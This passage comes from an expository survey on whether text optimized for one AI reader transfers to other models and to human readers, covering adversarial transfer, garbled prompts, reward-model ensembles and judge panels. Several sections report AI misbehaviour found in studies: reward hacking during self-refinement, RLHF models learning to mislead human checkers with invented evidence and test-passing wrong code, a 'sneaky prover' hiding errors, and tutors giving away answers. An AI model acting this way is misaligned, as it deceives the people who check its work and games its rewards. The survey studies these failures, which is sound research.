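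Later attacks combined momentum with random resizing of the image and smoothing of the changes, so a change had to work for more than one exact arrangement of pixels. With these methods, more steps could increase transfer. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao, Liu and Larson found in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) that earlier researchers had underestimated the transfer of attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer because they stopped after a few steps. For one pair of networks in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), success on the second network rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. Success on the training network can't exceed 100%, so the share that carried over was at least 0.718 by the end.

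The result can also depend on the held-out reader. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), extending an attack from 10 steps to 50 raised success on ordinary networks by an average of 6.9%, but on networks trained to resist attacks, the same method's success rose and then fell.

### Garbled prompts that many models understand

A search over arbitrary tokens has less freedom than one over embeddings, but it can still produce text that looks meaningless. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for garbled prompts with the same effect as readable ones. They collected 100 responses to an original prompt, then swapped tokens in a new prompt one at a time to make those responses as likely as possible.

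For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil," the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno." The researchers measured how far the model's distribution of responses to each new prompt diverged from its distribution for the original. The divergence was 3.7 for the garbled prompt and 19.4 for GPT-4's readable attempt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?"

They gave 100 such prompts, optimized on the open model Vicuna, to other models and had GPT-4 grade the responses. Vicuna-7B gave a fully faithful response to 71 of them. Twelve of the 13 other models did so for more than half, including Gemini Pro with 75 and GPT-4 with 62. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, with 36.

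These results don't show what share of the gain transfers, because the researchers didn't test the other models with the starting prompts. The search began from readable prompts GPT-4 wrote, and words such as "aerate soil" survived it, so ordinary information could explain much of the transfer. On the model used for the search, replacing a token in a garbled prompt usually changed the responses more than replacing one in the original prompt. The odd tokens therefore affected that model's responses, but they may not have affected those of the other models.

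Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the missing baseline in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a passage and inserted exclamation marks, then swapped tokens to help Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B reconstruct the original. They then asked these two models and five others questions about the passage.

| Questions | Readers | Shuffled text | Optimized text | Original text |
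|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two training models | 48% | 90% | 93% |
| Invented facts | Five held-out models | 54% | 80% | 98% |
| Simple arithmetic | Two training models | 16% | 31% | 74% |
| Simple arithmetic | Five held-out models | 27% | 54% | 88% |

The search started from the shuffled text, so the shares are about 0.62 for invented facts and 1.8 for arithmetic. The arithmetic share is probably high because several held-out models were better at arithmetic and could do more with a partly restored problem. Searching on two models at once may also have helped.

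Shuffling had destroyed information about how the words fit together, and the search restored some of it in a form that many models could use. A person would probably find the optimized passages very hard to read, because they mix the original words with scraps of code and foreign languages. A quirk that models share can therefore encode real information rather than merely raise a score.

Letting the search use any token ruined transfer in the listener game but not here, probably because the readers here had learned more in common. Large language models train on overlapping collections of text that include code and many languages, so they have similar associations even for odd fragments. The listeners had no common experience of most of GPT-2's tokens. If so, giving the search more freedom lowers the share of the gain that carries over mainly when it lets the search reach inputs that the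 readers haven't learned to treat alike.

### Where shared quirks come from

Experiments with image classifiers support the idea that training on common data produces shared quirks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature $f$ as any numerical property of an image $x$. With two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it helps predict the class. A useful feature is *non-robust* if small changes to the image can remove or reverse its correlation with the class. Such a feature may be invisible to people and still predict the right class on ordinary photographs.

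To test this, they took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a wrong class, and relabeled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labeled "cat." They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing. When they instead relabeled each class consistently as another, such as every dog as a cat, it was right 43.7% of the time. Relying on visible features would then have given wrong answers, so the classifier must have learned from alterations that people could hardly see. Network designs that learned more from these images were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier, as one would expect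 if transfer comes from shared features.

Goh (2019) objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features, and estimated that these could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy when the wrong classes were assigned at random. The original researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the fixed relabeling to rule out this explanation.

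Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that private quirks are also easy to find. Nakkiran attacked one classifier $f$ while keeping ten others, $f_i$, correct, by minimizing

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right],$$

where $L$ is a classifier's error relative to the given label. The ordinary attack fooled its own classifier 99.6% of the time and a newly trained one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack achieved 98.6% and 0.8%. Training a new classifier on the resulting mislabeled images also failed to teach it the real classes.

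Both attacks used ten steps and the same limit on pixel changes, yet the share fell from 0.52 with one to 0.01 with the other, so the range of allowed changes doesn't determine the share by itself. That range contains both shared and private quirks, and the search method affects which kind the search finds. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds exist and said they had never claimed otherwise.

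*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that invisible features are entangled with visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem.

### Does readable wording keep the share?

Requiring fluent language excludes pixels, unusual embeddings and garbled tokens. Melamed and colleagues tried penalizing improbable wording and, separately, limiting the search to tokens found in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 available. On 70% of prompts, the search matched the original prompt better without the penalty than with it. Limiting the tokens made no clear difference. They measured this match only on the training reader, so the effect of requiring fluency on transfer is unknown.

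A search limited to fluent text can still exploit one model's quirks. A 100-word prompt with just two acceptable choices for each word has about $10^{30}$ fluent versions, and the search can choose among them by how that model happens to react. Even with 15 ordinary tokens, Wang and colleagues' held-out listener scored 10 points below the training listener. In the chess study, Flash Lite's readable prompt made five of seven other models worse.

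Requiring fluent text could reduce the number of quirks but also make the remaining ones harder to notice. Someone reviewing a prompt would question a string of broken words but might accept a sensible phrase that happens to suit one model.

To separate these effects, researchers could run the same search with and without the rule, then compare the gains for held-out readers once both searches reach the same gain for the training reader. Comparing after the same number of steps could mislead, because a restricted search often makes slower progress. The share of its gain that carries over might be higher only because the search hasn't gone as far.

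The listener game comes close to the right comparison, since the training listener scored 90% with one vocabulary and 94% with the other. The small vocabulary clearly preserved the share of the gain that carried over to other listeners. But it limited the speaker to words that every listener had learned from the same kind of captions, which is a much tighter restriction than asking a modern language model to write fluent English.

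## Do human readers keep the gain?

Tests on other models can't settle whether a text also works better for people. Models with similar architectures and training data can share quirks, so a gain that carries over to five models may still not carry over to people.

### Models agree with each other more than readers do

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured how similarly models and people pick out what matters in a text. They used 120 web pages and 2,523 sets of highlights from a platform that one of them runs. The readers had highlighted for their own purposes and by default couldn't see one another's highlights. Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked every sentence on each page by importance, and each model's top fifth counted as its choice.

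Two choices can overlap just because both favour, say, sentences near the top of the page. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that position and length alone would produce:

$$\text{excess agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B| - \mathbb{E}\,|A' \cap B'|}{b}.$$

$A$ and $B$ are two choices of $b$ sentences each. $A'$ and $B'$ replace each chosen sentence with a random one of similar length from a similar place on the page. On a typical page of 70 sentences, each choice contained 14. Two readers' choices shared 4.1 sentences, 0.6 more than expected from the sentences' position and length. GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's choices shared 8.7, which was 2.8 more than expected.

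| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second answer from GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Two models (median of 153 pairs) | 0.093 |
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| A reader and the model closest to readers | 0.047 |

The best models predict one reader's highlights about as well as another reader does, so a single model is a reasonable stand-in for a single person. Six readers together predict another reader's highlights better than one reader does (0.056 compared with 0.036 on a smaller set of pages), because their individual tastes partly cancel out. Adding a second model helps much less than adding another reader, because the two models mostly choose the same highlights.

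Newer models agreed more with readers, but much more with each other. Agreement with readers rose from 0.013 for the 2024 models to 0.037 for the 2026 models, while agreement between models rose from 0.056 to 0.178. The newer models in the study were also more often large and proprietary, so their age may not be the cause of these increases.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers selected the highlights. They kept each model's top-ranked sentences, but readers don't rank their highlights, so when a reader had marked too many, the researchers removed some at random. When they cut the models' choices in the same random way, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap between models and readers. The study also left out people who highlighted little. Including more of them widened the gap, although about two-thirds of the widening came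 from the same difference between ranked and random cutting.

The models were also told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers highlighted without instructions. Telling one model to predict readers' highlights instead changed its choices a lot, so a common goal probably explains some of the agreement between models. The study can't show that shared training data is responsible, because the companies don't disclose what data they used. It also measures which sentences seem important, and a text can teach people something even if they and a model would highlight different parts.

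### Texts that helped people a little

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google had one Gemini model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for simplifying difficult texts. Two other Gemini models scored the simplified texts, one for readability and one for faithfulness to the original. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off, and then ran a large test on people.

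They then gave 4,563 people original texts, simplified ones or both, drawn from a set of 31, and asked multiple-choice questions. People answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was 14.6 points for medical research papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace/computer science, and 3.5 for law. If all six subjects had equal weight, scores in the other two, biology and literature/philosophy, must have fallen by about 2 points on average. Yet readers' confidence in their answers rose significantly in both.

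People clearly benefited overall, but we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the 824 rounds, because nobody read texts simplified with the first prompt. Those texts might have helped just as much.

Another approach is a simulated reader that behaves more like a person. A model asked to act like a student usually answers too many questions correctly. In *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a model answering directly got 91.6% of questions about science articles right, before and after reading combined, while students got 35.2%. The researchers gave the model five personas based on the students' answers, such as a cautious reader who remembers only the gist. They also let it answer only from a short memory of the article, added an "I do not know" option, and had it assign probabilities to the possible answers. With these changes, its accuracy fell to 39.1%.

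The simulator matched the average more easily than it predicted which articles people learn from. Without the final adjustments, simulated and human learning gains had a correlation of only about 0.26. In the normal model described earlier, selecting articles with such a simulator would produce about a quarter of the gain from selecting them with real readers. This estimate is rough, because the correlation also reflects noise in the students' results and differences between articles, abstracts and tweets.

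The researchers trained a small model on articles from which the simulated reader had learned something. They then compared its articles with those from a baseline system, using new participants and 20 topics.

| Measure | Baseline | Trained on selected articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 2.6 points ($p = 0.032$) |
| People's gain in accuracy | 44.6 points | 45.7 points | 1.1 points ($p = 0.695$) |
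| People's gain as a fraction of what they could still learn | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.058 ($p = 0.048$) |
| Simulated reader's gain on the same scale | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.048 ($p = 0.040$) |

Dividing 0.058 by 0.048 gives a share of about 1.2, but this is not clear evidence of complete transfer. The plain gain in accuracy barely changed, and the simulator's gains on individual topics correlated only weakly with people's. The baseline was also an agent-based system without this training, so it differed in more than the selection. A fairer comparison would give people articles from a model trained on the unselected articles, but the researchers tested that model's articles only on the simulated reader.

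In a separate comparison, people preferred the new articles to the baseline's 87% of the time. The difference in what people learned was much smaller, so a preference test could greatly overstate how much a text helps its readers.

Soós and colleagues only filtered training examples, which is mild optimization, and they warn that a model trained directly with the simulated reader as its reward could overfit to it. Bai, Zhao and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading*, propose a different kind of simulator, which models limits on attention, memory and time. It could be used to test layouts and summaries before anyone reads them, but the paper reports only predicted improvements.

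### Tutors trained on simulated students

AI tutors face the same problem, because a simulated student can improve for reasons that wouldn't help a real one. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys 88 studies of AI tutors. Fourteen used simulated students, and only 34 of the 88 measured any outcome for a learner or on a task. In one experiment it describes, a tutor rewarded for how often simulated students immediately solved the problem gave away more answers. Giving away answers raises the simulated students' success rate, but a real student who copies the answer may learn nothing.

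*StudentSim* trained a simulated student on real learners' data and rewarded a tutor for how much its advice improved the simulated student's answer. Experts rated this tutor as more accurate and better at guiding students than one trained on a model merely told to act like a student. This is a human check, but only of the teaching, and a tutor can impress experts without helping students.

*PEARL* (2026) tested transfer between models by checking whether its tutor still worked with other simulated students. It also had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of tutoring conversations. The reward model agreed with the teachers on 94.3% of the pairs with a large difference in quality, but on only 69.3% of the close ones. If a tutor late in training is mostly choosing between replies of similar quality, the reward will be least reliable at that stage.

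### Essays that stopped improving

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested how people's opinion of a text changes as it is repeatedly revised. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. A model judged each essay on grammar, depth, detail and style, and a second copy of the same model revised it. They repeated this five times with GPT-3.5 in both roles and five times with GPT-4 in both.

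Twenty-three people with a humanities background scored the essays on the same 1-to-10 scale the model used. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the model's stayed high. The human scores for depth, detail and style either stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few. Grammar was the only criterion on which both the human and model scores kept rising. So people got most of their benefit early, as the hypothesis predicts.

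One published example shows how little the later revisions could add. They changed a student's description of wind from "howling so loudly" to "howled relentlessly" and added two general sentences about leadership to the ending. The judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8 and then 9. The next revision left the text unchanged, but the judge lowered the score to 7.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay on its own gave lower scores, close to the human ones, so the gap between the judge and human readers was not just a general difference in taste between GPT-3.5 and people. The gap appeared when the judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both could see three instead of one. When one could see more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The revisions therefore suited a judge partway through a particular conversation.

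GPT-4 also gave higher scores than people did, but the human scores rose again in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. They compared only two models, which is a weak basis for predicting what current models would do.

### Answers that became more convincing

People can also respond to the same quirks as a reward model. An answer that sounds well supported can get a high score from the model and approval from a person even if it is uninformative. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people check the results.

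The question-answering task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes to check each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. In all three cases, people approved more outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs hardly rose.

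| Training reward | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so after the first kind of training people scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones.

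The untrained model often argued for a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow and passed the tests people tended to write. One such program passed every test written by the person checking it but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

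Part of the gain in reward carried over to human approval, but people became worse at telling correct from incorrect. A transfer test that only measures whether people like or believe a text can therefore favor the feature that misleads them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. The models were correct more often, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. For the programs, people's confidence also matched the facts better. But for the questions, the explanations became unconvincing, and people often chose "unsure."

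### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in school mathematics. They call a solution *legible* if people can easily check whether it is right. They first trained a GPT-4-family model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

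Seventy-five people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The solutions came from the model before training, at step 3,000 and at step 7,000. People could reliably tell right from wrong in the solutions from before training, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The decline was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check would matter most.

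The remedy was a game between two models, based on an idea from Anil and colleagues in 2021. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, judges them. The prover has two roles. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as the sneaky prover, wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for that batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward is

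$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,}\\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V \le 0.\end{cases}$$

The prover is meant to answer correctly in the helpful role and incorrectly in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all previous rounds, including those that had fooled earlier verifiers. They then reset the prover to its original state and trained it against the new verifier.

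Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One began by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade." Later solutions hid a single mistake in otherwise sound work. For a question about paint, one correctly added up 1,150 square feet of wall, but then divided by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the painters bought four gallons instead of three.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, it solved considerably more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that having one model find the answer and another write the explanation might narrow this gap.

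People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The same pilot tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, with no roles. Retraining the verifier made it harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly.

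In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, the solutions became repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to it, although better training settings might have helped. A weaker model may therefore be a better stand-in for a hurried person than a strong one.

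*JRE-L* (2025), a system for writing science journalism, also uses a small model as its reader. The paper first tried asking a model to rate readability directly, but the ratings didn't match human impressions. It then had the small model take notes on each article, so that an editor model could use poor notes to find where the writing was unclear.

The prover–verifier result depends on knowing the right answers during training, and school mathematics has unusually standard solutions. Sneaky versions of a summary or an essay would be harder to label.

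### Human results at several levels of pressure

Pan and colleagues' essay experiment comes closest to showing how the share of the gain that carries over to people changes as optimization continues. People and the training judge scored the original essay and all five revisions on the same scale. With GPT-3.5, the gain in human scores came early and then shrank, but with GPT-4 human scores later recovered, so the decline isn't inevitable. Five rounds are too few to show what happens in a long search.

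The mathematics study tested people at three points during training, and their ability to check the solutions declined. But the reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so the training did not optimize for a reader of the whole solution. In the prover–verifier game, people's results improved over several rounds, but each round used a new verifier. Those results show what happens as the training reader improves, rather than what happens as text is optimized harder for the same reader.

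The studies of simplified texts, science articles and misleading answers didn't test people on outputs from intermediate stages of the optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the results of a panel of models over hundreds of steps of optimization against one unchanging AI judge, but none of these human studies did the same with people.

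## Does optimizing for several readers at once keep more of the gain?

A search can use several training readers instead of one and keep the texts with the best combined score. A phrase that helps only one of ten readers then raises the average by a tenth of that reader's gain, while good advice raises all ten scores. In the listener game, training the speaker on 30 listeners closed the gap between those listeners and new ones. But the image skill optimized for two models didn't help the other models.

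### How averaging changes the share

In the normal model, averaging the scores of $m$ readers leaves the text's information unchanged and averages the readers' quirks. If every quirk has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average quirk has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

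The quantity $m_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective number of readers*. If the readers' quirks are independent, it equals $m$. Ten readers whose quirks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent readers, and adding more such readers can never raise the count above 2.

For a person who has none of these quirks, the share is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I) + \sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}}.$$

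With both variances equal to 1, choosing the best of 100 candidates gives:

| Training readers | Effective number | Each training reader's gain | Person's gain | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.50 |
| 10, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.12 | 2.01 | 0.65 |
| 10, independent | 10 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 0.91 |

In this model, optimizing for more readers raises the share of the gain that carries over, but that share still doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

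Testing on another model could make the correlated panel look much better than it is. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 comes from a quirk that all models share. Going from one training reader to ten then raises the share of the gain that carries over from 0.75 to 0.97 for an eleventh model, but only from 0.50 to 0.65 for the person.

When quirks are rare and large, averaging over several readers can make another reader's gain rise with more candidates instead of falling. In the earlier example of the 20-point phrase, B's gain fell from 2.27 with a hundred candidates to 1.37 with a thousand. If ten training readers each have a different phrase like this, such phrases are ten times as common, but each adds only 2 points to the average. B's gain then rises from about 2.2 with a hundred candidates to about 2.4 with a thousand.

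### The mean, the worst case and a penalty for disagreement

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of several reward models:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j R_j, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_j R_j, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar R - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2.$$

Suppose five readers give one text scores of 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another text 5.6 each. The first text has the higher mean, 5.8 to 5.6, but the second has the higher worst-case score, 5.6 to 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty lowers the first text's score to 4.5, so the second text ranks higher on that measure too.

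The two cautious rules help most against rare, large quirks. In the example with ten phrases, none of the phrases affects the lowest score, and B gains the full 3.24 points from a thousand candidates. When quirks are normally distributed with equal size and correlation, however, disagreement carries no information about the error in the mean, so penalizing it only adds noise to the selection.

Optimizing for the worst case also requires the readers' scores to be comparable. If one reader is much weaker or stricter than the others, its score will nearly always be the lowest, and the search will optimize for that reader alone. For prompts, using the lowest gain over the starting text instead of the lowest score would avoid some of this problem.

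None of the rules can detect an error that all the readers share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a common part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. For $m$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{m-1}{m}\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The error that judges share doesn't appear in their disagreement. Five judges who all overrate long answers by the same amount agree perfectly, and their scores would look the same if long answers really were better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

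### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues used a setup like the one in Gao and colleagues' study, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Each ensemble contained five proxies that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy with clean labels and by about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score didn't decline under the worst-case rule or the disagreement penalty, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy.

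Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it without a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Ensembles of four and five usually performed about equally well.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

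These models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but gave different scores to the texts that best-of-n selected. The table shows gains for the 3-billion-parameter models on summaries of Reddit posts, with shares calculated from the published scores.

| Candidates | Training reader's gain | Gain, same pretraining | Gain, different pretraining | Share, same | Share, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
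| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The transferable share, measured directly at several levels of pressure, is almost constant. Between two candidates and the largest number tested, the share that carried over to readers with different pretraining fell by less than 0.04 in all six combinations of size and task (summaries and assistant replies). The normal model predicts a constant share. But 64 candidates is mild optimization, and all these readers learned from the same preference data, so the share that carries over to people could be lower and could fall as optimization increases.

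The higher share for models with the same pretraining means that they have pretraining errors in common. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore removes less of the error. With the table's shares, the normal model predicts that using five reward models with the same pretraining raises the share for a new, differently pretrained one from 0.76 to 0.83, and that using five with different pretraining raises it to 0.94.

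A larger reward model ranked the results in the order this predicts. With 64 candidates and the mean of five reward models' scores, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 90.0% of the time when the reward models had been pretrained separately and 87.3% when they shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. With separate pretraining, using the lowest score gave 88.3% and penalizing the standard deviation gave 89.5%.

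Reinforcement learning optimized the summaries much further. The table shows the larger reward model's scores for summaries after training with 220-million-parameter reward models, using the mean for the ensembles. The KL penalty weakens from left to right, so optimization pressure increases.

| Training readers | Penalty 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
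| Five, same pretraining | −0.79 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five, different pretraining | −0.78 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

When the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining, the score peaked later and slightly higher, but then fell below its level at the strongest penalty shown. With 770-million-parameter reward models, the same kind of ensemble was still improving at the weakest penalty, where the single model's score had started to decline.

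Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five habits that averaging couldn't remove because every member of the ensembles rewarded them. About 8% of replies in the assistant's training data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of its replies were. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

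The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they counted different things as errors. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and to judge the results, so any bias in that model counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues judged results with a larger reward model and also with a separate language model that was not trained on the preference data. The language model detected more overoptimization than the reward model did.

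### How many independent readers does a panel contain?

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem of shared pretraining, because the models can still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

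Adding more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on similar questions. Replacing redundant judges worked better. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two of the most accurate models with less accurate but more distinctive ones raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy.

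Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were most correlated among the best models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a set of answer comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent models. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between those from the same company.

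Smaller open models made different mistakes, so adding five of them to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures only how much errors overlap, so a panel can become more independent while becoming less accurate.

These figures measure whether judges fail on the same questions, but a search depends on whether readers overrate the same versions of a text, so the figures can't go directly into the formula for the share. Even so, they make it unlikely that the effective number of models is close to the nominal number.

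Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of judges by having them select answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and five judges chose among them. On 120 test problems, the five together picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overstated the chosen answers' quality less. None of the more elaborate rules for combining the judges' scores clearly beat the plain mean. The small model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so this was a difficult setting for any judge.

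A mixed panel can still fail in longer training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics using the average verdict of four models, including the one in training. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the panel's reward kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes another error that judges can share. If they have the same doubts about certain answers, the model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and using a jury of judges does not fix this.

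### Skills written from several models' experience

The largest reported benefit from using several models comes from agent skills. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks, such as extracting tables from documents and repairing data pipelines. In one experiment, a rewriter revised skills after reading traces (records of models attempting the tasks). Skills based on traces from several models reached 73.1% accuracy in tests across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's traces, depending on the model.

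Averaging scores filters out changes that suit only one reader, whereas pooling traces shows the rewriter more kinds of mistakes, including some that a strong model never makes. Belikova and colleagues found that weaker models' traces produced more transferable skills, which fits this explanation.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of varied experience with a single reader. GPT-oss-120B attempted all the tasks, while four different rewriters revised skills for presentations and spreadsheets. Using up to five training tasks instead of one raised the score on new tasks in all eight comparisons, by 5.5 to 30.7 points and 17 on average. The multi-model skills beat the best single source by 13.7 points, so variety of experience could plausibly account for all of that lead.

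This evidence is suggestive at best, since each of those comparisons used only three test tasks. In a similar experiment with a Qwen model and five skill-writing systems, more varied tasks helped three systems and hurt two. The multi-model result also compares final scores instead of gains. Its pooled traces came from all the source models, so some of the tested models may have been training readers.

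Separating the two explanations would require four versions of each skill, written from traces of one model on one task, one model on several tasks, several models on one task, and several models on several tasks. Each version would use the same number of traces. Testing them on a model that supplied no traces would show whether using several models adds anything beyond using several tasks.

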